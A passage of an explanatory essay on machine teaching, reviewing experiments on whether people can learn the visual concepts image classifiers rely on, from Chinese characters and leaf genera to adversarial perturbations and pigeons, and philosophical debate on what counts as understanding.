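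A success can also be misleading, so after three failures and then one success, the concept is almost as likely to be unlearnable as learnable. A second independent success largely settles the question in favor of learnable.

The 60% figure is invented, and real experimenters rarely know how often their teaching algorithm succeeds on learnable concepts. An algorithm that nobody has tried on similar material might succeed on only 10% of them, and its failure would then be almost no evidence that a concept is unlearnable.

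### A failed lesson in Chinese characters

EXPLAIN, the algorithm that favours typical images with clear highlights, failed on one of its three tasks. Mac Aodha and colleagues used it to teach three handwritten Chinese characters, those for grass, mound and stem. Learners scored 46.4% on the test, while people who saw random images without highlights scored 47.1%. Guessing would have scored 33%. Hundreds of millions of people read Chinese, so the problem had to be the lesson or its length. Someone who saw only the two groups' scores might instead have concluded that outsiders can hardly learn these characters.

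One image seems to have caused much of the poor performance. The fourth example showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and the vast majority of learners named it wrongly. They did worse on the grass character in the test, and Mac Aodha and colleagues suspect that this early, difficult example had misled them. EXPLAIN's sequence was fixed, so all of its roughly 40 learners saw this image at the same point, and the group tested only one lesson. Random selection gave each person a different sequence, so one badly placed image could affect only a few people.

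The researchers then made two changes, one of which was to replace the network's feature space with one based on human judgements. Fifty-one workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 24 images and grouped those that looked alike, without knowing which character each image showed. If a worker put images A and B in one group and C in another, the researchers recorded that A was closer to B than to C. An algorithm used 414,160 such comparisons to give each image a position in a five-dimensional space.

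The other change was to judge the clarity of the highlights by eye instead of estimating it automatically, as the original method did. The researchers inspected all 717 highlights and judged 589 of them good. They called a highlight bad if it didn't clearly mark the strokes that distinguish the character.

| Lesson | Feature space | Clarity scores | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, labels only | Not used | Not used | 47.1% |
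| Random images with highlights | Not used | Not used | 58.9% |
| STRICT, labels only | Network's | Not used | 51.9% |
| STRICT, labels only | People's judgements | Not used | 53.1% |
| EXPLAIN, with highlights | Network's | Automatic | 46.4% |
| EXPLAIN, with highlights | People's judgements | By hand | 65.4% |

EXPLAIN gained 19 points, which is too much to attribute to chance with groups of about 40, but we can't tell which change was responsible. STRICT is a partial check because it uses the feature space but not the clarity scores, and it gained only 1.2 points. The hand scoring may therefore have produced most of EXPLAIN's gain. However, with groups of this size, the margin of error on such a gain is about 8 points either way. EXPLAIN also depends more on the feature space than STRICT does, because it uses the space to decide which images are typical.

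The hand scoring also made clarity matter much more. In EXPLAIN's formula, an unclear highlight leaves a rule with more weight than a clear highlight of the same character does. With the automatic scores, the difference was at most about a fifth. The researchers gave good highlights a difficulty of 0 and bad ones 1,000, so a bad highlight left a rule with twice as much weight as a good one. Even accurate automatic scores would have had little influence on which images the algorithm chose.

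To separate the causes, Mac Aodha and colleagues would have needed to give both kinds of score the same influence and add two more groups, one with the new space and automatic scores and one with the old space and hand scores. Testing several different sequences from each version of the algorithm would also have helped, because the new lesson may have just avoided the unlucky fourth image.

The original trial had already shown that people could learn the characters, since those who saw random images with highlights scored 58.9%. A researcher interested only in learnability could have stopped after that trial. People taught by the repaired algorithm scored 6.5 points higher, but the groups were too small to establish a difference of that size reliably.

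The same repair may not be possible for an unfamiliar model concept. Workers can group characters by appearance because they see the strokes that matter. If a model relies on a texture that workers don't notice, their groupings will leave it out, and a teacher that uses those groupings can't deliberately choose examples that show it. Researchers could check for this problem before the lesson by testing whether any simple rule in the human feature space reproduces the model's categories. If one does, people can probably learn the concept without learning to notice new features.

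### Categories with several kinds of member

Johns and colleagues' adaptive method did no better than random selection on the leaf images. Each of the four categories was a genus, a group of related species, and these did not all look alike. Learners typically assumed that each category had one characteristic appearance and often concentrated on a single species. With three teaching images per category, a lesson could easily leave some species out.

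A mistake of this kind can look like a limit on human ability. Suppose each genus contains three equally common species and a learner recognises one from each. If the learner guesses on the rest, the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = 50\%$$

More practice under the same assumption of three species per genus might not raise this score if the learner keeps treating the other leaves as odd exceptions. Scoring each species separately would reveal the problem, since the learner would be nearly perfect on some leaves and guess on the others. Telling people at the start that each category contains several kinds of leaf might solve it.

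Model concepts could easily have this structure, because a network can put an image in a category if it contains any one of several unrelated patterns. The group of tissue patches behind the fat-related cancer feature may be such a mixture.

### When the teacher and learner group things differently

In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) created a mismatch between teacher and learner. The teacher was a program that had a grid of items divided into categories. It found the centre of each category on its grid, revealed the label of one item per category, and left a person to label the rest. To create the mismatch, the researchers swapped items on the teacher's grid but not on the learner's, so an item from the middle of a category on the teacher's grid could lie at the category's edge on the learner's.

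The experiment involved 480 people, 20 in each of 24 conditions. Some saw a blank six-by-six grid, and others saw a seven-by-seven grid of stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by features such as neck length. The categories were either the four quarters of the grid or its columns.

People generally did better when the two grids matched more closely. When the categories were columns, the correlation between this match and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs (p = 0.027) and 0.59 for the blank grid (p = 0.22). Each correlation uses only six levels of mismatch, so the second result is compatible with no effect.

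Sucholutsky and colleagues also found, by simulating teachers' mistakes, that a good match could make up for many of them. Every teacher in the experiment gave correct labels, and the researchers afterwards scored people's answers against a key in which they had changed some labels at random. Scored this way, people did about as well with a teacher who had an alignment score of 0.8 and 40% of the labels wrong as with an error-free teacher who had a score of 0.3. The size of this trade-off is uncertain, because a teacher who really had the wrong labels would also have chosen different examples.

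The broader result still matters for machine teaching because a researcher would naturally use the most accurate network available as the teacher. If that network groups images differently from people, a less accurate one might teach them better.

Even with a close match, several people who had to learn columns divided the grid into tile-like patterns instead. Sucholutsky and colleagues think people strongly expect categories not to form columns. The concept is about as simple as a concept can be, and one sentence of instruction would presumably have taught it.

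Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, proved that a teacher that knows neither the learner's representation nor the rules the learner is considering can do no better than random examples unless it interacts with the learner. With interaction, it can find suitable examples efficiently. The proof assumes that the learner never contradicts an example already seen, a condition people don't always meet. The result is still a good reason to try both random examples and an adaptive teacher before calling a concept unlearnable.

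### How could an experiment separate the causes?

An experiment meant to find out why people fail should also teach participants a control concept, one that similar people have already learned from similar images in a known number of trials. Results on several such concepts would also provide an estimate of the teacher's success rate to replace the invented figure in the calculation above.

The experiment should use teachers that are likely to fail for different reasons. One could show random examples with labels, another could adapt to each person using human similarity judgements, and a third could exaggerate the feature that matters. Each group of learners should be paid for correct answers and continue until its scores have not risen for several sessions.

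An artificial learner should study the same examples as the human learners. It should not start with the teacher's feature space, because a near-copy of the teacher might learn from a lesson that would be useless to anyone else. Before the lesson, the human learners should take the side-by-side test described earlier to check that they can see the relevant feature in pairs of images.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
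|---|---|
| People also fail the control concept | Low motivation, a confusing task or too short a lesson |
| The artificial learner fails too | Too few examples, unrepresentative examples or noisy labels |
| One teacher succeeds and the others fail | Poor teaching by the others |
| Scores are still rising at the end | Too little practice |
| People can't tell the pairs apart, even after practice with feedback | Information below the perceptual threshold on that display |
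| People pass the other checks but every teacher fails | A limit of memory or attention, or a good lesson that nobody has tried |

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) used a design close to this one in *Feature blindness*. They made images from 30 to 55 coloured patches, arranged in five segments, and taught people to sort them into five categories. In one experiment, each group of ten people saw images in which a single feature identified the category. They completed 500 practice trials with feedback and then took a test of 75 new images, on which chance accuracy was 20%.

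| Feature that determined the category | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Colour and position of one patch | 17.5% |

The first two features served as controls. The same procedure taught people whole-figure colour almost perfectly, so a confusing task or general lack of effort can't explain the failures. Neural networks learned all four features, so the images contained the information, although the networks trained repeatedly on 2,000 images. In a separate check, people could point to where a single patch had been after it disappeared, with a typical error of a quarter of the patch's width, so the features were visible.

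Malhotra and colleagues then told new participants what kind of feature to look for, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered more money. People still scored at chance on the single segment and the single patch. The researchers think the task overloads memory, because a learner has to remember five segment colours and compare them with those in earlier images.

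People also ignored these features when an easier one was available. In other experiments, the overall shape of the figure predicted the correct category in 80% of the practice images, while the colour of one segment predicted it in all of them. People learned the shape and remained at chance on the colour. People may therefore fail to learn a model's feature because the images contain a more familiar one that works nearly as well.

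Even this thorough set of failures doesn't show that the features are unlearnable. All the lessons showed randomly generated images one at a time. A teacher could show several members of a category together, so that people could find the shared colour without relying on memory, or simply list the five colours and their categories. Most people could probably use such a list, at least for the segments, but the experiments didn't test this.

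### Adversarial features

The strongest candidates for truly unlearnable concepts come from adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that completely alter a network's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that perturbations work because networks rely on "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the correct category in ordinary images but that a slight change to the pixels can reverse. The paper calls these features incomprehensible to humans. The prediction of race from chest X-rays is a weaker candidate, because nobody has tried to teach people the features behind it.

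In one experiment, researchers trained networks on images that look mislabelled. They might take a photograph of a dog, change it slightly so that an existing network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". A new network trained only on such images learned to classify ordinary photographs of cats and dogs. It can't have learned this from the visible animals, so it must have learned it from the slight changes. An artificial learner can therefore learn a useful concept from images in which people see only wrong labels.

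Later work complicates this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of network weights. A bug affects the model's answers and so belongs to the model's concept, but learning it would teach a person nothing about cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because if they were, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

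Some of these features may also be less alien than they look. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), a network that could learn only from non-robust features did well above chance on a test where only robust features were useful, so the two kinds seem to share underlying patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations contain features people can identify, even when nobody designed them to.

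Researchers disagree about how untrained people respond to adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people strange patterns that a network had classified with high confidence, such as a golden blob classified as a bagel. When choosing between the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When choosing among 48 labels, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

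Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that a person needed only two matches in 48 to count as agreeing with the network more often than chance, and that 45% of people choosing blindfolded would pass. On average, people matched the network on only 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. Dujmović and colleagues then gave people four labels that all fitted an image's obvious colours or shapes. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% for people given random alternatives. The earlier matches had mostly come from people making sensible guesses based on superficial features.

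Those patterns were also easy to see, unlike the perturbations that make the best candidates. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested much subtler changes. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, each altered towards a different wrong category, with no time limit. They might be asked which of two nearly identical pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. When no colour value changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time.

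The human effect is tiny but reliable (p = 0.002 with 389 people), and it grew as the changes became larger, so people perceive at least some of the signal. But the usual side-by-side check could easily miss it, because one person would have to judge about 4,900 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing 52% from guessing. Veerabadran and colleagues made the changes using several networks together, which probably favours features that many models share over the bugs of a single one.

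Participants had no feedback, so their 52% accuracy doesn't show how well people could do with training. Nobody appears to have trained people to recognise subtle perturbations. An experimenter could begin with large changes, give feedback after every pair, and gradually reduce the changes to 2 levels, much as L-WISE fades out its enhancements. About 200 test pairs per person would be enough to detect an improvement to 60% on new photographs. If people stayed near 52% after weeks of paid practice while an artificial learner succeeded on the same pairs, the case for a perceptual limit would be much stronger.

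*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the possibility that even people who learned to recognise the perturbations might not use them to categorise things. Someone who can see that a photograph shows a cat doesn't need a faint pattern that indicates the same thing. To test whether the pattern is useful to people, researchers would need categories that participants can't already tell apart.

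Software could also amplify a non-robust feature until anyone could see it. But if the software needs the network to find the feature in each new photograph, people will be reading the model's output rather than applying its concept themselves.

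## Does correct classification after teaching show that people understand the concept?

After a lesson, a person might give the model's answer on 36 of 40 new images without help. They have clearly learned something, but philosophers disagree about whether this shows that they have the concept. Some hold that reliable performance on new cases is enough, while others hold that the person must also grasp why the feature matters and what would change the answer.

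### The case for performance

Most people can recognise a dog without being able to define "dog". In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise its instances. He argues that a dog owner can understand a correct explanation of dogs' acute sense of smell without any theory of what makes an animal a dog. The proposal also fits professional chick sexers, who are hardly ever wrong but often can't say how they decide.

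The obvious objection is that people may have learned to classify correctly by rote. Strevens describes a physics student who has learned to draw the forces on a block sliding down a slope. The student correctly draws the push of the slope against the block but doesn't fully grasp it. Beginners find this force hard to accept because the slope seems to be doing nothing. A defender of the performance view can reply that students at this stage tend to leave out or misplace such forces in less familiar cases. If so, the student lacks only the ability to draw the forces correctly in more cases, and a more varied test would show this.

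In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) applies a similar standard to machines. By this standard, an agent understands a property of something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that deep-learning systems often meet this standard, although they fall short of the scientific ideal. A person who can reliably do what such a system does would presumably meet the standard too.

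### Pigeons and breast cancer

If classifying images correctly is enough to show that a learner has a concept, then some pigeons have a concept of breast cancer. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) showed four birds images of breast tissue and gave them food for pecking the correct one of two coloured buttons. Each bird trained on 12 benign and 12 malignant images at a given magnification, and accuracy rose from 50% to 85% in 15 days. The researchers then mixed in 24 new images and rewarded any answer to them, so that the birds couldn't learn from the test. The birds scored 85% on the new images and 87% on the familiar ones.

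The birds had not simply memorised the images, but they may have relied partly on colour and brightness, since the malignant samples tended to be darker and higher in contrast. The researchers trained four other birds on images with a single hue and roughly equal brightness. These birds also learned the training images but did significantly worse on new ones, though still better than chance. The first test had not shown that colour and brightness might matter, even though it used new images.

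A test with new images does reveal rote memorisation. Another four pigeons spent 80 days learning to tell benign from malignant masses in mammograms. On the first day of testing, they averaged 71% correct on familiar images and 50%, the chance level, on new ones.

Someone who holds the performance view can accept that the successful birds had a concept, though a narrower one than a pathologist's. The benign image they found hardest was densely packed with cells, and one of the difficult malignant images had unusually few. A rule such as "crowded cells mean cancer" would misclassify both, while a trained pathologist can classify them easily.

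### The case for knowing why

The rival view starts by distinguishing knowing that something is so from understanding why. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that the primary objects of understanding are causal relationships in the world or, more broadly, relationships between what is possible and what is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) cites Robert Nozick's similar idea that to understand a thing is to locate it in a network of possibilities. Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, holds that people understand better the closer they come to scientific knowledge of the explanation.

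These ideas imply abilities that an experimenter can test. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) discusses the philosopher Hills's list of such abilities. According to this list, someone who understands why a mole is probably cancerous can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and infer the diagnosis from the facts that explain it. They can also say what would follow if those facts were slightly different, and what would explain a slightly different diagnosis. Nothing suggests that a pigeon has these abilities. A person who scores 36 out of 40 might have them, but an experimenter can't tell from the score.

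After machine teaching, a person may understand why the model gives its answer without understanding why the feature goes with the category in the world. For example, someone who discovers that a network tells huskies from wolves by the snow can predict that putting a husky in snow may change the network's answer. They understand the network fairly well, but they haven't learned anything about wolves.

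Even on Strevens's account, recognition is not enough for the second kind of understanding. To understand why something happens, a person has to grasp a correct explanation of it, and recognising the properties in the explanation is only part of grasping it. Pathologists can learn to recognise tumour cells beside fat without learning why patients with this feature die sooner.

### Can a model supply the explanation?

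Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that our understanding of the things networks predict is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the networks' opacity. Sullivan compares three equally opaque networks. One identifies melanoma from photographs, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Another predicts diseases from medical records, and the evidence linking it to their causes is weaker.

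The third network predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. With five photographs of each man, it picked out the gay man in 91% of pairs. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming. A person could therefore learn to match this network perfectly without understanding how sexual orientation develops.

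One objection is that link uncertainty and opacity can't be separated. Researchers who don't know which features a network uses can't check whether those features are related to the disease. Beisbart adds that a network can provide this kind of understanding only if it contains an explanation, and scientists usually don't know whether it does. The two sides may be closer than they seem, because Sullivan later accepts that the high-level features a model relies on matter, though its inner details don't.

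Teaching experiments can help researchers investigate whether a model's feature has a plausible connection to a disease, if people learn the feature and can point to it. But the learners' scores are not evidence for that connection.

### Succeeding by another rule

A good score may not even show that the learner uses the model's feature. Suppose a network classifies moles by how ragged the border is, and a learner classifies them by size. Large moles usually have ragged borders, so the learner matches the network on 90% of images without noticing the borders.

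On a random test of 40 images, only about four can reveal that a learner is judging by size instead of the border. That learner will get the same total score as someone who looks at the border but makes mistakes on 10% of images. The lesson may not correct the learner either. Twenty random teaching images contain, on average, about two that contradict the size rule, and about one learner in eight will see none.

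Experimenters who suspect that learners are using size can check the images on which the size and border rules disagree, but four such images are too few. A learner who uses the border but misclassifies 20% of images will get at least two of the four wrong 18% of the time. With 20 such images, the same learner will get half or more wrong only about 0.3% of the time, so the experimenters have to deliberately add more of them.

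Researchers also have to think of the proxy, which can be difficult. Sullivan's medical-records network surprised its developers by struggling to predict uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. They suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested was a poor sign of who was ill. This suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

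### Agreement on errors

Experimenters can look for a shared rule without guessing the proxy by checking whether the learner and the model make mistakes on the same images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call this error consistency and measure it with Cohen's κ:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

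Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors are unrelated. Their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the person and the model are each right 80% of the time, unrelated errors give an agreement of 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. On 100 images, the two cases look like this:

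| | Unrelated errors | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the person right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the model right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

The number of shared mistakes triples, although neither the person's accuracy nor the model's changes. The same number would result if the person were right or wrong together with the model on half the images and independently of it on the rest.

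A κ of 0.5 is less impressive if it comes from a short test. With 40 images, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.36. Differences in image difficulty can also raise κ, because some images are harder for everyone. If half the images are hard, and the person and the model both get every easy image and 60% of the hard ones right, κ will be 0.25 even if they use different rules.

The learners' κ should therefore be compared with that of people who studied the same images with ground-truth labels, or with their own κ before the lesson. The chick-sexing experiment made such a before-and-after comparison. Untaught people can already have a κ above zero. Geirhos and colleagues found almost no consistency between people and networks on line drawings, but *LAION-C* (2025), which tested newer models on unusual images, reports values from 0.15 to 0.45.

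A low κ can also mislead. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that κ can't be high when the model and the person differ greatly in accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, κ can't exceed about 0.41. If one is perfect and the other isn't, κ is always 0. Researchers should therefore report the highest κ possible at those accuracies alongside the κ they measured. With more than two categories, they should also check whether the wrong answers match, because κ counts any two wrong answers as agreement.

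Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They compare two programs that sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs the sorted list. It matters more with a learner and a model, because they may agree on every test image and still follow rules that give different answers on other images.

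### Matching pictures

People can also classify images correctly by finding the most similar picture in a reference set. In an experiment published in 2011, dermatology researchers in Edinburgh asked people to classify 12 photographs of skin lesions, some with the help of a program containing 68 reference photographs of five common types. Users picked the reference that looked most like the lesion, and the program chose further screens based on their picks until they settled on a final match. At the start of a two-week dermatology placement, medical students with the program were right 99% of the time, and students without it were right 16% of the time. By the end, the students without it had reached 51%. Twenty members of the public who used the program scored 96%.

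The comparison was uneven because students without the program had to write the diagnosis from memory. The researchers had also chosen typical photographs and arranged the references by similarity and, to some extent, by diagnosis. They acknowledged that they had not shown any learning. Without the reference pictures, users might have done no better than other novices, but nobody tested this.

People who classify by matching may still have learned the concept. In the exemplar models described earlier, ordinary classification is a kind of matching. A person who remembers the reference pictures and can match new lesions to them has a usable skill. The important questions are whether they can do this without the pictures in front of them, and how well they classify a lesion that resembles none of them. The experiment by Colin and colleagues did not answer the first question, because people could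 look back at the training images during the test.

### Stronger tests

One way to test understanding is to show people images on which rival rules give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, so that the answer showed whether the viewer relied on shape or texture. Their participants had not been taught a model's concept. The exceptions in the 2026 cartoon-bug experiment served the same purpose, but the concept was not a model's. The fox and husky tasks of Colin and colleagues come closest to testing a model's concept this way, because the network had misclassified half of their images.

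One way to test understanding is to show people an image, propose an edit, and ask whether it would change the model's answer. Running the model on the edited image gives the correct answer. Some edits should affect the taught feature and others should be equally noticeable but irrelevant, so that people can't succeed by assuming that every large change matters. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) reports a similar test for single units of a network, in which people judged how covering part of an image would affect a unit's response. The participants' choices agreed only moderately with each other (κ up to 0.40). Of the simple rules that the researchers compared with these choices, the best match was one based on saliency, which is roughly how much a region draws the eye. This kind of test therefore also needs a check for whether people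 are relying on a proxy such as saliency.

Testing transfer to images from a new source can expose learners who rely on one scanner's quirks. L'Imperio and colleagues used new slides from another hospital in their 2023 study of the tumour adipose feature, but did not compare the pathologists' scores with the model's. In 2025, Ai, Langer and colleagues went further by changing the subject matter from electrical circuits to water pipes and ordered lists.

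Asking learners to describe what they looked for can reveal a proxy that nobody had considered. But people can repeat a definition without knowing how to apply it, and some skilled classifiers, such as chick sexers, can't describe the concept they use. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that people can be wrong about whether they understand something, so learners' confidence is a poor guide too. Researchers therefore have to check the descriptions, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) did by comparing ratings of grooming in real mug shots with the model's predictions.

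**Teaching another person.** One reason to check whether people understand a concept is to find out whether they can explain it to others. To test this, a learner would write instructions, and a second person who had never seen the model's labels would use them to predict its answers. Tschandl and colleagues did something similar in 2020, when a lecturer taught medical students the sun-damage clue, but they scored the students against the true diagnoses rather than the network's answers. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since some people who understand a subject teach it badly.

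Tests of this kind could also be added to the chess study, in which grandmasters had to match AlphaZero's moves but not explain them. A player who understands the purpose of a move should be able to say which small change to the position would make that move a mistake.

### What different uses require

Performance may be all that matters for sorting photographs. A volunteer who labels birds for a survey doesn't need to know why a species has a red crown, as long as the new photographs resemble those in the test and the survey can tolerate some errors. Levenson and colleagues suggest that even pigeons could be useful for checking the quality of medical images. When the researchers compressed tissue images to 4% of their original size, the birds' accuracy fell from 94% to 73%. A hospital would want to detect that kind of loss before changing its software.

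Before using the concept at another hospital, a clinician needs to pass a test on images from that hospital. The clinician may not need to explain the feature, but someone has to check that it indicates disease rather than a difference in equipment.

Auditing a model requires understanding why it gives its answers, including the wrong ones. Good auditors can predict where the model will fail and which edits will change its output, and this matters much more than their own accuracy at diagnosis. Someone who always names the animal correctly would be a poor auditor of the husky network, because they would miss the cases where the snow causes its errors.

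Scientists who want to use a model's concept need to understand it most fully. They have to describe the feature precisely enough for others to test it, and find out why it is correlated with the outcome. So does anyone deciding how to act on the concept, as people would have to do with insights from microscope AI. For example, people could learn from the network that detected low haemoglobin partly from eyeliner to guess more accurately who is anaemic, but they would need to know why the two are correlated to tell that removing the eyeliner wouldn't treat the anaemia.
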